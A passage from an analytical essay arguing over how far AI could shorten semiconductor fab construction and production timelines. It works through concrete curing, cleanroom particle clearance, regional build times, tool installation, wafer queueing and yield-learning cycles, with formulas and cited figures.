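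Some suppliers go ahead without a guarantee. When the American company Cymer, which ASML later bought, asked Trumpf for an EUV laser in 2005, Peter Leibinger, who ran Trumpf's laser business, gave the project a 5% chance of commercial success. He approved it anyway, partly because he wanted his researchers to work for a demanding outside customer. He has credited family ownership with the patience the project needed in its first decade, according to Frontier | Winston.

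## Building the factory: concrete, cleanrooms and installation

A chipmaker can't use an EUV machine until it has a cleanroom to put it in. In Kaohsiung, TSMC took 25 months to get from the start of construction to the first machines. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, Coleman attributes part of such delays to chemistry and physics, writing that concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength and that particles in a new cleanroom need time to settle. Ordinary concrete does take about a month, but builders can usually continue long before then, and cleanrooms don't rely on particles settling.

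### Why builders count 28 days

Concrete is sand and gravel held together by cement paste. It hardens through hydration, a reaction between cement and water whose products grow into the gaps between the grains and lock them together. The reaction slows after the first few days. The National Precast Concrete Association, a US trade group for makers of factory-cast concrete parts, estimates that concrete reaches about 75% of its 28-day strength in seven days. Some cement pastes keep hydrating for years.

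The 28 days come from a testing convention. Under the American code for structural concrete, engineers crush sample cylinders at 28 days unless the project documents name another age, according to the American Concrete Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Tests at three and seven days are usually only for monitoring progress. Some specifications also forbid builders to use a concrete part before it is 28 days old, however strong it already is, so that wait is a precaution rather than a chemical limit.

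Many mixes are strong enough much earlier than 28 days. FHWA, the American federal highway agency, collected data from 17 paving projects in 13 states and found concrete meeting its 28-day strength requirement in seven days. Most of the contractors had used extra cement, which costs more and makes cracking more likely. *Feasibility and Advantages of Accepting Concrete Other Than 28 Days* (Saunders, Milla and colleagues, 2022) also reports that most contractors now reach the required strength well before the test date. Very thick pours, which may include a fab's heaviest foundations, are an exception because engineers often design them to gain strength more slowly.

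### What heat can and cannot do

Warm concrete hardens faster. Engineers measure the effect with the equivalent age, t_e, which is how long the concrete would have needed at a reference temperature to harden as much:

t_e = Σ exp[−(E/R)(1/T − 1/T_ref)] × Δt

T is the temperature of the concrete during each time interval Δt, and T_ref is the reference temperature, both in kelvins. R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. E is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the reaction responds to temperature. NRMCA (2021), a trade association for ready-mixed concrete producers, suggests 42 kilojoules per mole for ordinary Portland cement.

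With the activation energy E rounded to 40 kilojoules per mole, E/R is 40,000/8.314 = 4,811 kelvins. At 40°C, with a reference of 20°C, the difference in brackets is 1/313.15 − 1/293.15 = −0.000218. The exponent is therefore about 1.05, and exp(1.05) = 2.85. A day at 40°C counts for as much as 2.85 days at 20°C, so the concrete needs 28/2.85 = 9.8 days at 40°C to match 28 days at 20°C.

| Temperature of the concrete | Equivalent days gained per day | Days to match 28 days at 20°C |
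|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 0.56 | 50 |
| 20°C | 1.00 | 28 |
| 30°C | 1.72 | 16 |
| 40°C | 2.85 | 10 |
| 60°C | 7.17 | 4 |

The formula is more reliable for the first week than for later strength, because concrete that cures hot gains strength quickly but can end up weaker. Builders also most need a strength estimate in the first week, because they have to decide when to remove the moulds or load a floor. With temperature sensors in the slab, they can estimate its strength without waiting for a cylinder test. Saunders and colleagues say this method, called maturity testing, is becoming standard practice in Louisiana and saves time and money.

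Builders can't heat all concrete, and in a thick foundation the difficulty is often keeping it cool enough. Hydration gives off heat, which escapes slowly from a thick pour, and if the core gets much hotter than the surface, the concrete cracks. Very hot concrete can also crack later through delayed ettringite formation, in which a mineral that normally forms within hours grows inside concrete that has already hardened. To prevent this, *Temperature Control Requirements for the Construction of Mass Concrete Members* (Gross, Eiland and colleagues, 2017) recommends a maximum of 71°C or 85°C, depending on the mix. The American Concrete Institute's construction standard allows up to 70°C and a difference of up to 19°C between centre and surface, according to ForConstructionPros' *How to Plan and Manage Curing for Mass Concrete Pours*.

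### Faster concrete, with and without AI

AI has already helped to find a concrete mix that gains strength faster. *BOxCrete* (Baten, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than 500 strength measurements from 123 mixes to predict a new mix's strength over time. The model's typical error was 690 pounds per square inch (psi), about a sixth of the 4,000 psi that a floor might need. That is accurate enough for choosing which mixes to try, but engineers still have to crush samples of the one they pick. Collecting the training data also took time, because some samples had to age for 28 days before testing.

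Meta, which released the model, used one of the model's mixes for part of a data centre floor in Rosemount, Minnesota. According to Meta's *AI for American-Produced Cement and Concrete* (2026), the concrete reached full structural strength 43% faster than the original mix. ENR's *Amrize, Meta Partner on Low-Carbon Concrete for Minnesota Data Center* gives the threshold as 4,000 psi and reports that, according to Meta, crews could install the server racks sooner. These are Meta's own figures, and the gain is probably a matter of days. If the original mix needed a week, the new one would need four or five days, depending on what "43% faster" means. Laboratory checks and the engineer's approval stayed the same.

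Builders have had much faster-hardening concrete for decades. Chemists developed calcium sulfoaluminate cement in the late 1950s, and concrete made with it typically reaches 4,000 psi in three hours, according to CP Tech Center's *Calcium Sulfoaluminate Cements* (2024). Builders typically specify 4,000 to 5,000 psi at 28 days. Calcium sulfoaluminate concrete also shrinks only about a fifth as much as ordinary concrete when it dries. California road crews use rapid-strength concrete to replace highway slabs overnight, closing a lane at 11 pm and reopening it at 5 am, according to ForConstructionPros.

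One of the five findings that Coleman says would change his mind is concrete that reaches full strength in hours without making the structure weaker. Such concrete more or less exists already, yet fabs still take years to build. He meant this finding to test whether the waiting times set by chemistry are fixed. For concrete they aren't, because a different cement has a shorter minimum curing time.

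Fab builders have reasons to stay with ordinary cement. Fast-setting cement costs more and can start to set within about 15 minutes, which leaves crews little time to place it. Builders have mostly used it for pavements, runways and repairs, and it releases heat so quickly that it would be a problem in a thick foundation. To save time, fab builders can order precast columns, beams and floor panels, which harden in a factory while crews prepare the site. With a suitable mix, a precast part can reach its required strength in a day.

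### How much of the schedule is concrete

Crews keep working while concrete hardens, pouring a large floor in sections and moving from one to the next. The wait delays the project only where one pour has to support another, as when a column stands on a new foundation. The following example assumes six levels that must be poured in sequence, a number invented for illustration, and compares the total wait with the 25 months between the start of construction and the first machines in Kaohsiung.

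| Wait at each level | Total wait | Share of 25 months |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 168 days | 22% |
| 7 days | 42 days | 6% |
| 3 days | 18 days | 2% |
| 3 hours | Less than a day | About 0% |

If a builder did wait 28 days at every level, continuing as soon as the concrete was strong enough could save four months. Concrete that hardened instantly would save only another six weeks.

Concrete can take longer to dry than to harden. Cleanroom floors usually have a resin coating to stop the concrete from shedding dust, and the coating may blister if the slab beneath it is damp. A common rule of thumb allows a month of drying for every 25 mm of thickness, so a 150 mm slab would need six months. Drying is slow because the water has to move out through fine pores. Scheduling can't speed this up, but builders can shorten the wait by using a mix with less water, running dehumidifiers, or applying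 a primer that tolerates moisture. They can also install pipes and ducts overhead while the floor dries.

### Why cleanrooms do not wait for dust to settle

In still air, a particle half a micron across with the density of water falls only about 10 microns a second, so it would take about three and a half days to fall 3 metres. A particle a tenth of a micron across would take about 40 days. The air in a working room is never that still, and even a slight draught lifts such particles again.

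Fabs use fans and filters instead. In a well-mixed room with perfect filters and no new particles, the concentration after t hours is

C(t) = C₀ × e^(−nt)

where C₀ is the starting concentration and n is the number of times an hour that the fans replace the room's air with filtered air. A hundredfold drop takes ln(100)/n = 4.6/n hours. With 300 air changes an hour, that is 55 seconds. With only 20, it is 14 minutes. In the most sensitive areas, air flows straight down from the ceiling at roughly 0.4 metres a second and sweeps particles out in less than ten seconds.

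People, machines and building work keep adding particles. If they release S particles an hour into a room of volume V, and filtered air replaces the room's air n times an hour, the concentration levels off at S/(nV) within minutes. Waiting longer does not make the room cleaner, so builders have to remove the sources or filter more air.

Coleman says the air must meet ISO Class 1, the strictest cleanroom grade. Elsewhere in the same post, he gives a limit of 10 or 100 particles of at least half a micron per cubic foot, which corresponds to the much looser ISO Classes 4 and 5. Fabs can use a less clean room because wafers travel between machines in sealed pods, and the machines filter the air around the wafers.

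### What does take time in a new cleanroom

Crews spend most of the time cleaning up after construction, which they do in stages. They finish the drilling and cutting, then vacuum and wipe every surface, including those above the ceiling and under the raised floor. Then they restrict access, put on cleanroom clothing, start the filtered air and wipe everything again. If a pipe later needs another hole in the wall, they have to clean that area again. Better planning could prevent a lot of this repeat cleaning, because many late holes come from design changes or from two contractors wanting the same space.

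Waiting for airborne chemicals to clear is closer to the kind of wait Coleman has in mind. New paints, sealants, plastics and cables give off vapours, and fresh concrete can release ammonia. These gases pass through particle filters. Ammonia is especially harmful in lithography because it neutralises the acid that forms in the exposed resist, which spoils the pattern. The emissions fade over weeks or months, faster if the room is warm and well ventilated. Chemical filters can remove much of what remains, and builders can choose materials that emit less. AI could help choose those materials, but someone still has to measure the air in the finished room.

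Technicians also balance the airflow by adjusting fans and dampers until every area gets enough air and the cleaner rooms have slightly higher pressure than the rooms around them, so that air leaks outwards. Each adjustment changes the flow elsewhere, so they repeat the process several times. A good computer model of the building could give them starting settings that need fewer corrections.

Certifying a cleanroom takes a minimum amount of time, but it is short. The international standard for cleanrooms, ISO 14644-1, requires each air sample to be large enough to contain 20 particles if the room is exactly at the limit for its class. For half-micron particles in Class 4, the limit is 352 per cubic metre, so each sample needs 57 litres, which an ordinary particle counter draws in two minutes. A 40,000-square-metre cleanroom needs 1,080 sampling points, so one counter would run for 36 hours,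 and ten could finish in half a day.

A Class 1 cleanroom may contain at most ten particles of 0.1 micron or larger per cubic metre, so each air sample would take 71 minutes. One counter would need 53 days to sample the whole room, while 50 counters would need about one day. Analysis cannot make such rare particles appear sooner, but the owner can shorten the test by buying more counters.

### Construction times in different countries

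*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has the best long-run comparison of construction times. The roughly 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. More recent figures from the fab builder Exyte, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, also include the months of design and permitting before construction.

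| Region | VerWey, construction to production | Exyte, before construction | Exyte, construction | Exyte, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days | – | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Europe (VerWey includes the Middle East) | 690 days | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| China | 701 days | – | – | – |
| United States (VerWey: the Americas) | 736 days | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |
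| Southeast Asia | 781 days | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |

Southeast Asia is the slowest region in VerWey's data but the second fastest in Exyte's, perhaps partly because VerWey averages three decades of fabs of every kind. Exyte's figure of 13 months for construction in Taiwan is also hard to reconcile with Kaohsiung, where the first machines arrived after 25 months. Semiconductor Digest reports that Exyte counts the time until a fab can start making wafers, but for a leading-edge fab, 13 months can hardly cover more than constructing the building.

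Even so, both sources report that fabs take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, and VerWey's data show the gap widening. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while Taiwan's rose from 610 to 642. Fabs became larger and more complicated everywhere, so size and complexity alone cannot explain the American slowdown.

VerWey blames permits for much of the rise in construction times, but his figures start when construction starts, so they leave out the permits a company needs before it can break ground. Lost experience may explain more of the rise. Companies built 55 fabs on new sites in the United States in the 1990s and only 22 in the 2010s. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte says Taiwanese builders put up fabs so often that they can work from drawings with half the detail Western builders need. With so few US projects in the 2010s, a handful of slow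 ones could also have raised the average.

In Exyte's figures, building a fab takes 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan, with eight of those months coming before construction and 11 during it. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, unlike American ones. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 35 million hours and 40 hours a week per person, a 24-month build needs about 8,400 workers on average, and a 13-month build needs about 15,500. Even if an AI planned the job perfectly, the faster build would still need the extra workers unless the plan also cut the hours of work.

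The months before construction are mostly spent on desk work and waiting. In the United States, state and local governments grant most of the environmental permits, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. AI could draft the applications in days and check them for errors that would get them sent back. Officials would still have to review them, and could work faster only if they also used AI or if the law required less review. Congress has already exempted some fabs from federal environmental assessments. Negotiations can also cause delays. TSMC has told Texas officials that whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab there depends on a property tax cut, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

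### Kumamoto and Arizona

TSMC's first fabs in Japan and the United States make a useful comparison because the company built them at almost the same time. In Kumamoto, in southern Japan, construction began in April 2022 and the fab opened in February 2024. It was in mass production by the end of that year, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. That was about 32 months after construction began. Crews worked day and night, the Japanese government paid a large share of the cost, and the site is next to an existing Sony chip plant, in a region with many experienced suppliers. The fab's chips are also easier to make, since they are older kinds that need no EUV machines.

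TSMC announced the Arizona fab in May 2020 and began building in 2021. Volume production started in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), although other accounts give early 2025. The slowest part came after the first machines arrived. TSMC celebrated their arrival in December 2022, less than two years after construction began and sooner than in Kaohsiung. It then needed about two years to reach volume production, compared with about one in Kaohsiung. The ceremony may have come before most of the building was ready, so the real difference between the two sites was probably smaller.

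In July 2023 TSMC said that it could not find enough workers skilled at installing machines in a fab, and that it was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. TSMC already used the manufacturing process in Taiwan, so engineers did not have to invent it in Arizona. The delay therefore came largely from workers' inexperience with installing the machines.

The second Arizona fab suggests that such delays shrink with practice. TSMC was installing machines there in October 2026 and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. On that schedule, installation and qualification will take about a year, as in Kaohsiung. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that TSMC has cut its building time abroad from about six quarters to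 four or five, and attributes this to experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management. A whole project takes much longer than six quarters, so the figure must cover only part of the work, but a cut of 17% to 33% is substantial.

TSMC also brought forward production at its second fab, at one point planned for 2028, because American customers asked for chips sooner. The building was complete by April 2026, according to ABC15's *TSMC accelerates critical chip production in Arizona. Here's the new timeline*. Production was still more than a year away, so faster concrete work would have made no difference at that point.

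| Fab | Start of construction | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2021 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | April 2022 | End of 2024 |
| TSMC Kaohsiung, first phase | October 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | By December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Samsung Yongin, first fab | October 2026 (planned) | 2029 (planned) |

Fabs starting now have similar schedules. Samsung allows roughly three years for its first fab at Yongin in South Korea. Officials in Jeonnam-Gwangju, another Korean region, hope construction will start in 2027 and mass production in 2030, according to The Korea Times. TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of its Arizona site on 4 December 2026. Chipmakers know what current AI can do and badly want more capacity, yet they are not planning to build much faster than they did in 2022.

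### Connecting the machines

Before a machine arrives, crews run pipes and cables to its spot and build a rigid base that keeps out vibration. They then move the machine in, level it, and connect it to power, gases, purified water, exhaust and vacuum pumps. By Exyte's averages, the 2,000 machines in a large fab need about 100,000 connections in all.

Some of this work has a minimum duration. Technicians test each gas line for leaks, then flush it with dry gas until the moisture inside falls to a few parts per billion, which takes time because water clings to the pipe walls. But crews can flush hundreds of lines at once, so the total time depends mainly on how many trained people the fab has and how often they must redo work. In a hypothetical fab with 100,000 connections that take an average of 20 hours of work each, 1,000 technicians working 40-hour weeks would need 50 weeks, and 2,000 would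 need 25.

EUV machines take longer to install than most tools. Coleman's estimates leave three or four months for setting one up in the fab. The first High-NA machine reached Intel in December 2023, and Intel announced in April 2024 that it had assembled the machine and was starting to calibrate it. Some of this work repeats what ASML did in Veldhoven, because ASML takes each machine apart for shipping. Technicians have to align the modules again, pump out the air, let temperatures settle and print test wafers.

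The set-up work will grow with ASML's output. If each machine takes four months to set up, then by Little's law 65 machines a year means about 22 in set-up around the world at any time, and 110 means about 37. ASML and its customers would need roughly two-thirds more specialists by 2028. Cutting the set-up time to three months would reduce the 37 machines to about 28. AI could help by diagnosing faults remotely and guiding less experienced technicians, like those TSMC had to train in Arizona.

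The wait for machines also limits the benefit of constructing the building faster. If a chipmaker decided on a new fab in December 2026 and built it as fast as Exyte's figures for Taiwan, the building would be ready in July 2028, but EUV machines ordered at the time of the decision might not have arrived yet. Finishing the building six months earlier might only leave it empty for longer. According to Semiconductor Engineering, chipmakers sometimes leave shells empty on purpose, because the machines account for about half of a fab's cost and companies delay buying them when demand is weak.

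### What better planning has achieved so far

Builders hope to save time with digital twins, detailed computer models of a fab that they update as work goes on. An engineer can see in the model that a duct and a gas pipe will need the same space, and move one before anyone cuts metal. Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test how the fab's systems will run before the fab exists. At an industry panel covered by Semiconductor Engineering, a manager at the construction company Bechtel said that all its sites use tablets that overlay the planned pipes on a view of the real building.

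The evidence for these tools is thin. Most of it comes from companies that sell them, and neither Blaschitz nor the panel said how many months the tools save. The panel also reported that the models are so large that engineers have to cut them into pieces to load them onto a tablet, and that robots that scan a site to check the work are extremely slow. TSMC claims a saving of more than 20% from AI, but this is the company's own figure and concerns the stage after the building is finished.

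Builders have also moved work off the site, without needing AI to do it. Contractors assemble sections of pipework and equipment in workshops while other crews put up the building. According to Paul Fullam of Jacobs Engineering, off-site work used to make up 20% to 30% of the labour hours on a fab, and customers now want 50% or more. American shipyards sped up the building of Liberty ships in a similar way. Off-site assembly demands more from designers, who have to decide early where to divide each section and how to ship and lift it. AI could help them design quickly and carefully, so it might save more time here than by rearranging the work on site.

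Coleman expects AI to save three to six months, about a sixth of the construction times he gives. That seems high for Taiwan, where builders have already removed much of the waste, but it may be too low for the United States. An American project that matched Exyte's figures for Taiwan would finish 19 months sooner with the same concrete and filters, and eight of those months would be saved before construction starts.

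## Processing wafers and raising the yield

Once technicians have connected the machines, wafers take months to get through the fab, and engineers need several rounds of wafers before most of the chips work. Coleman thinks AI could do little to shorten either delay. He is probably too pessimistic about the months in the fab, since wafers spend most of that time in queues. His case is stronger for the repeated rounds, because engineers still learn things from real wafers that they can't learn from simulations.

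### Where the months go

The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that a wafer goes through up to 1,400 process steps, according to an EmbeddedRelated article on fab cycle times. Tom's Hardware puts the figure for modern fabs at about 5,000, probably because it counts steps more finely. The association says turning bare silicon into a finished wafer takes 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging and testing can add another six weeks.

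Engineers often estimate the cycle time from the number of mask layers, because each mask means another round of deposition, lithography and etching. In 2017 Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that fabs average 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer and that the best take 0.8. EmbeddedRelated collected other estimates of up to 2.8 days. The table shows Leachman's figures multiplied by typical numbers of layers.

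| Process | Mask layers | Days in the fab at 0.8 per layer | Days at 1.5 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40-50 | 32-40 | 60-75 |
| 14 nm and 10 nm | 60 | 48 | 90 |
| 7 nm, without EUV | 80-85 | 64-68 | 120-128 |
| 5 nm, without EUV | 100 | 80 | 150 |

EUV machines need fewer passes, and so fewer mask layers. TSMC's 5 nm process, which uses EUV, takes about three months, according to an early analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. TSMC's 3 nm process takes much longer. Newer processes add steps of every kind. The number of EUV masks alone nearly doubled between 5 nm and 3 nm, according to a chart in Ishimaru's *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024).

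Exposures take up very little of this time. Wafers travel in lots of 25, and an EUV machine running at 160 wafers an hour exposes each lot in just over nine minutes. Eighty exposures at that speed would take 12.5 hours. A faster lithography machine therefore raises a fab's output but hardly changes how long a wafer spends there.

Wafers spend most of their cycle time waiting. In a conventional fab, a standard wafer takes 120 days and a top-priority one takes 50, according to in-house data from the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus in Koike's *Up and Running with Rapidus* (2025). Even priority wafers wait a little. In *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tassel, Kovács and colleagues simulated a fab in which one type of priority lot took about 1.4 times the theoretical minimum. If the same ratio holds for the 50-day wafer, the minimum processing time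 is about 36 days, and a standard wafer waits for the other 84. Its cycle time would then be 3.3 times its processing time, close to the industry's rule of thumb of about three.

### Steps with a real time floor

Some of the 36 days come from chemistry. Atomic layer deposition, for example, builds a film in cycles. The machine lets in a gas that sticks to the wafer until it has covered the surface, and then pumps out what is left. It lets in a second gas, which reacts with the first, and pumps again. Each cycle adds roughly 0.1 nm, so

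time = (film thickness ÷ thickness per cycle) × seconds per cycle

Growing a 5 nm film by atomic layer deposition takes about 50 cycles. At four seconds per cycle, a machine that treats one wafer at a time needs about 200 seconds per wafer. The cycles cannot be made much shorter, because the gas needs time to reach the bottom of deep, narrow holes, and any leftover gas must be cleared before the next half of the cycle or it would spoil that step.

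Fabs can raise output by treating many wafers at once, though each wafer then takes longer. Suppose a batch furnace holds 100 wafers but needs a minute per cycle because its chamber is larger. The 50-cycle film then takes 50 minutes instead of 200 seconds, so each wafer spends 15 times as long in the machine. But the furnace uses only 30 seconds of machine time per wafer, so it processes nearly seven times as many wafers in the same period. Some newer machines avoid the pumping by moving the wafer between zones that each hold one gas, which lowers the minimum time the film takes.

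Thermal oxidation, in which hot silicon reacts with oxygen or steam to form a layer of glass, offers a different trade. The oxygen has to pass through the existing oxide to reach fresh silicon, so growth slows as the layer thickens. The Deal-Grove model, from 1965, describes this as

x² + Ax = B(t + τ)

where x is the thickness and t is the time. A and B depend on the gas and the temperature, and τ corrects for the fast growth at the start. The table uses the constants that Deal and Grove measured to work out the time for a layer 100 nm thick.

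| Gas and temperature | Time to grow 100 nm |
|---|---|
| Dry oxygen, 1,000°C | 114 minutes |
| Dry oxygen, 1,100°C | 38 minutes |
| Dry oxygen, 1,200°C | 17 minutes |
| Steam, 1,000°C | 7 minutes |

Leading-edge transistors use far thinner oxide layers, for which the model is less accurate, but fabs face the same choice between speed and quality. More heat speeds up the reaction but also makes the atoms that engineers placed in the silicon drift out of position. Steam is much faster than dry oxygen but produces a poorer insulator. The minimum time therefore depends on the quality the chip needs. AI could help find a gas or a temperature profile that produces the same film sooner, though engineers would have to check it on wafers.

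### Why wafers wait

The length of a queue depends on how busy the machine is and how irregularly work reaches it. In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for a single machine:

mean wait ≈ V × u/(1 − u) × mean processing time

Here u is the machine's utilisation, the share of the time it is busy, and V measures irregularity. V is the average of two values of (standard deviation/mean)², one for the gaps between arrivals and one for the processing times. It is 0 when arrivals are evenly spaced and every job takes the same time, and about 1 when the gaps and processing times are as random as the gaps between phone calls.

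When V is 1, wafers wait an average of 0.95/0.05 = 19 processing times for a machine that is busy 95% of the time, and four for one that is busy 80% of the time. Fabs group machines that can do the same job, so each lot can go to whichever is free first. The last column applies a standard extension of Kingman's formula to a group of ten machines.

| Utilisation | Wait at one machine, V = 1 | Wait at one machine, V = 0.5 | Wait at a group of ten, V = 1 |
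|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| 98% | 49 | 24.5 | 4.6 |

Waits are given as multiples of the processing time. A wafer that waits 1.7 times as long as the processing time at each step takes 2.7 times its total processing time to finish, which is roughly what real fabs achieve.

A fab could easily shorten its cycle time by starting fewer wafers. If it ran its groups of ten machines at 80% utilization instead of 95%, cycle time would fall by more than half, but output would fall by 16%. Few owners would accept that loss while customers are short of chips. INFICON's *FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples* accounts for this trade-off by defining capacity as the output a fab can sustain without exceeding a target cycle time, such as three times the processing time.

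The other way to reach 80% is to buy about 19% more machines. A fab can't do this with EUV machines while ASML is sold out, but it can with much of its other equipment. Davidson and Hadshar's argument about cheap machines and labour applies well here, since only the cost of idle equipment keeps these queues long.

### How much scheduling software could save

Lower variability would shorten the queues without reducing output. If V fell from 1 to 0.5, the wait at a single machine running at 95% would fall from 19 processing times to 9.5. Alternatively, the fab could keep the wait at 19 processing times and run the machine at 97.4%, which would raise its output by about 2.6%.

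Breakdowns, maintenance, rework and recipe changes all add variability, according to *The Three Fundamental Drivers of Fab Cycle Time* by INFICON, which sells fab software. Variability also spreads, because wafers that leave one machine irregularly arrive irregularly at the next. When INFICON asks fab staff what adds most to cycle time, they usually name equipment downtime, according to its *Commonly Reported Wafer Fab Cycle Time Contributors*.

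AI could reduce downtime by checking more quickly whether a repaired machine is fit for production. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* estimates a reduction of 30%, or about 15 hours per failure, which implies that a typical failure now stops a machine for about 50 hours. TSMC already uses AI to judge when a machine's chamber needs cleaning, so technicians don't stop the machine unnecessarily.

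Software can also choose which lot each machine should take next. In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to do this in a detailed simulator that runs on data from a real fab. They trained the agents on 21 scenarios and tested them on ten others, each covering 90 shifts.

| Rule for choosing the next lot | Throughput compared with first in, first out |
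|---|---|
| Random choice | −21.2% |
| Shortest processing time first | +13.9% |
| Best AI agent | +20.7% |

Most of the gain comes from a simple rule. The best agent beats that rule by about 6% (1.207/1.139 = 1.06). Even that may overstate the benefit, because the data cover about a month, which is less than a leading-edge wafer's cycle time, so a policy that favours quick jobs can score well by delaying slow ones.

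Real fabs also already use better dispatching rules than first in, first out. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) describes a plant where experts have tuned a separate set of rules for each group of machines. The plant has more than ten times as many products as the best-known public test model, and some of its machines cannot do every job their group handles. There is more room for AI to improve dispatching in such a complicated plant, but it has to improve on rules that experts have spent years adjusting.

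Besides the scheduling rule, the number of machines that can do a job strongly affects how long wafers wait. If engineers have approved only two of ten machines for a certain recipe, and those two are busy 95% of the time, the average wait rises from 1.7 processing times to more than nine. To approve more machines, engineers must run test wafers and compare the results. TSMC's use of AI to validate new machines more quickly could therefore shorten queues as well as the start-up of a fab.

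### Priority lots and the Rapidus experiment

Fabs can already get a few wafers through quickly by marking their lots as "hot", which moves them to the front of every queue. For the most urgent lots, staff may keep the next machine free until the lot arrives. Other lots then wait longer and machines stand idle, so only a small share of wafers can have priority.

Tassel and colleagues' simulation suggests that better scheduling can add little for hot lots. The lot type that took 1.4 times its theoretical minimum averaged between 13.96 and 14.09 across the scheduling variants they compared, against a minimum of 10.1. This matters for process development because engineers often give their experimental wafers priority. A fab has to change its equipment to speed those wafers up much further.

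Rapidus is trying this at its fab in Hokkaido, Japan, by replacing batch machines with ones that process a single wafer at a time. Wafers then don't have to wait for a furnace to fill up or for 99 others to finish.

| Rapidus's figures | Standard wafers | Top-priority wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional fab with some batch machines | 120 days | 50 days |
| Single-wafer machines throughout | 50 days | 15 days |

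A 15-day cycle time would be unprecedented for such an advanced process, according to Bits&Chips' *Rapidus bets on ultra fast cycle time at 2nm*. Rapidus says its first lot, in June 2025, took 12 days and 19 hours. That lot produced test transistors, which need fewer wiring layers than a finished chip, so it may not have gone through the full process. In simulations from 2000 that Ishimaru presented, single-wafer machines cut cycle times by up to 40%, and by up to 60% when lots were also reduced from 25 wafers to 13.

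The drawback is that single-wafer machines are expensive and some have lower throughput than the batch machines they replace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. If Rapidus bought too few, queues would build up and the time saving would disappear. Still, its plan shows that much of the apparent minimum processing time comes from the choice of machines. Dividing the 15 days by the same factor of 1.4 gives a minimum of about 11 days, compared with 36 in a conventional fab.

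### How engineers raise the yield

Each learning cycle tests a suspected cause of some of the faulty chips. Engineers usually vary the treatment between wafers in the same lot, so one lot can test several settings. A batch furnace limits this because it gives every wafer inside the same treatment, which is another reason Rapidus prefers single-wafer machines.

Engineers can start a new lot every day, so they can run many experiments a year. But an experiment that builds on an earlier one has to wait for its results. The number of successive cycles in a year is about 365 divided by the sum of the days in the fab and the days of analysis. The next table assumes that people need 14 days to analyse the results and choose the next change, and that AI needs one day.

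| Days in the fab | Cycles a year, 14 days of analysis | Cycles a year, 1 day of analysis | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 11% |
| 50 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 25% |
| 15 | 12.6 | 22.8 | 81% |

Faster analysis helps much more in a fab that processes wafers quickly. AI adds ten extra cycles a year when wafers take 15 days, but only one about every three and a half years when they take 120 days.

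Engineers can also avoid some full runs. In a short loop, they process a wafer through only the steps they want to study. A test of one wiring layer might need five mask layers instead of 80. At 1.5 days per layer, that takes about a week instead of four months. Engineers also put small test structures in the strips between chips, where the saw will later cut. Probes can measure transistors there as soon as the first wiring is in place, weeks before the wafer is finished. Short loops miss faults that arise only when a later step disturbs an earlier one, so engineers still need some full runs.

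Large AI processors benefit most from a better yield. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that escape them is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. A chip of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a standard lithography machine can print, has a yield of 20% when D is 0.2. About 60 such chips fit on a wafer, so 12 of them work. If each learning cycle removes 20% of the defects, six cycles bring D down to 0.052 and the yield up to 66%, or about 39 working chips. The fab then supplies more than three times as many chips from the same number of wafers. The real gain is smaller, because chipmakers can sell some damaged chips with the faulty parts switched off.

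How long this takes depends on the length of each cycle and how well engineers choose their changes. The following illustrative example starts from priority wafers that take 50 days.

| Case | Defects removed per cycle | Cycles needed | Days per cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analyse the results | 20% | 6 | 64 | 384 days |
| AI analyses them in a day | 20% | 6 | 51 | 306 days |
| AI also chooses better changes | 36% | 3 | 51 | 153 days |
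| The same, with 15-day wafers | 36% | 3 | 16 | 48 days |

Making the analysis almost instant saves 78 days. Choosing better changes, which halves the number of cycles needed, saves another 153 days. Coleman is right that AI cannot shorten a wafer run, but doesn't consider that a better engineer would need fewer runs.

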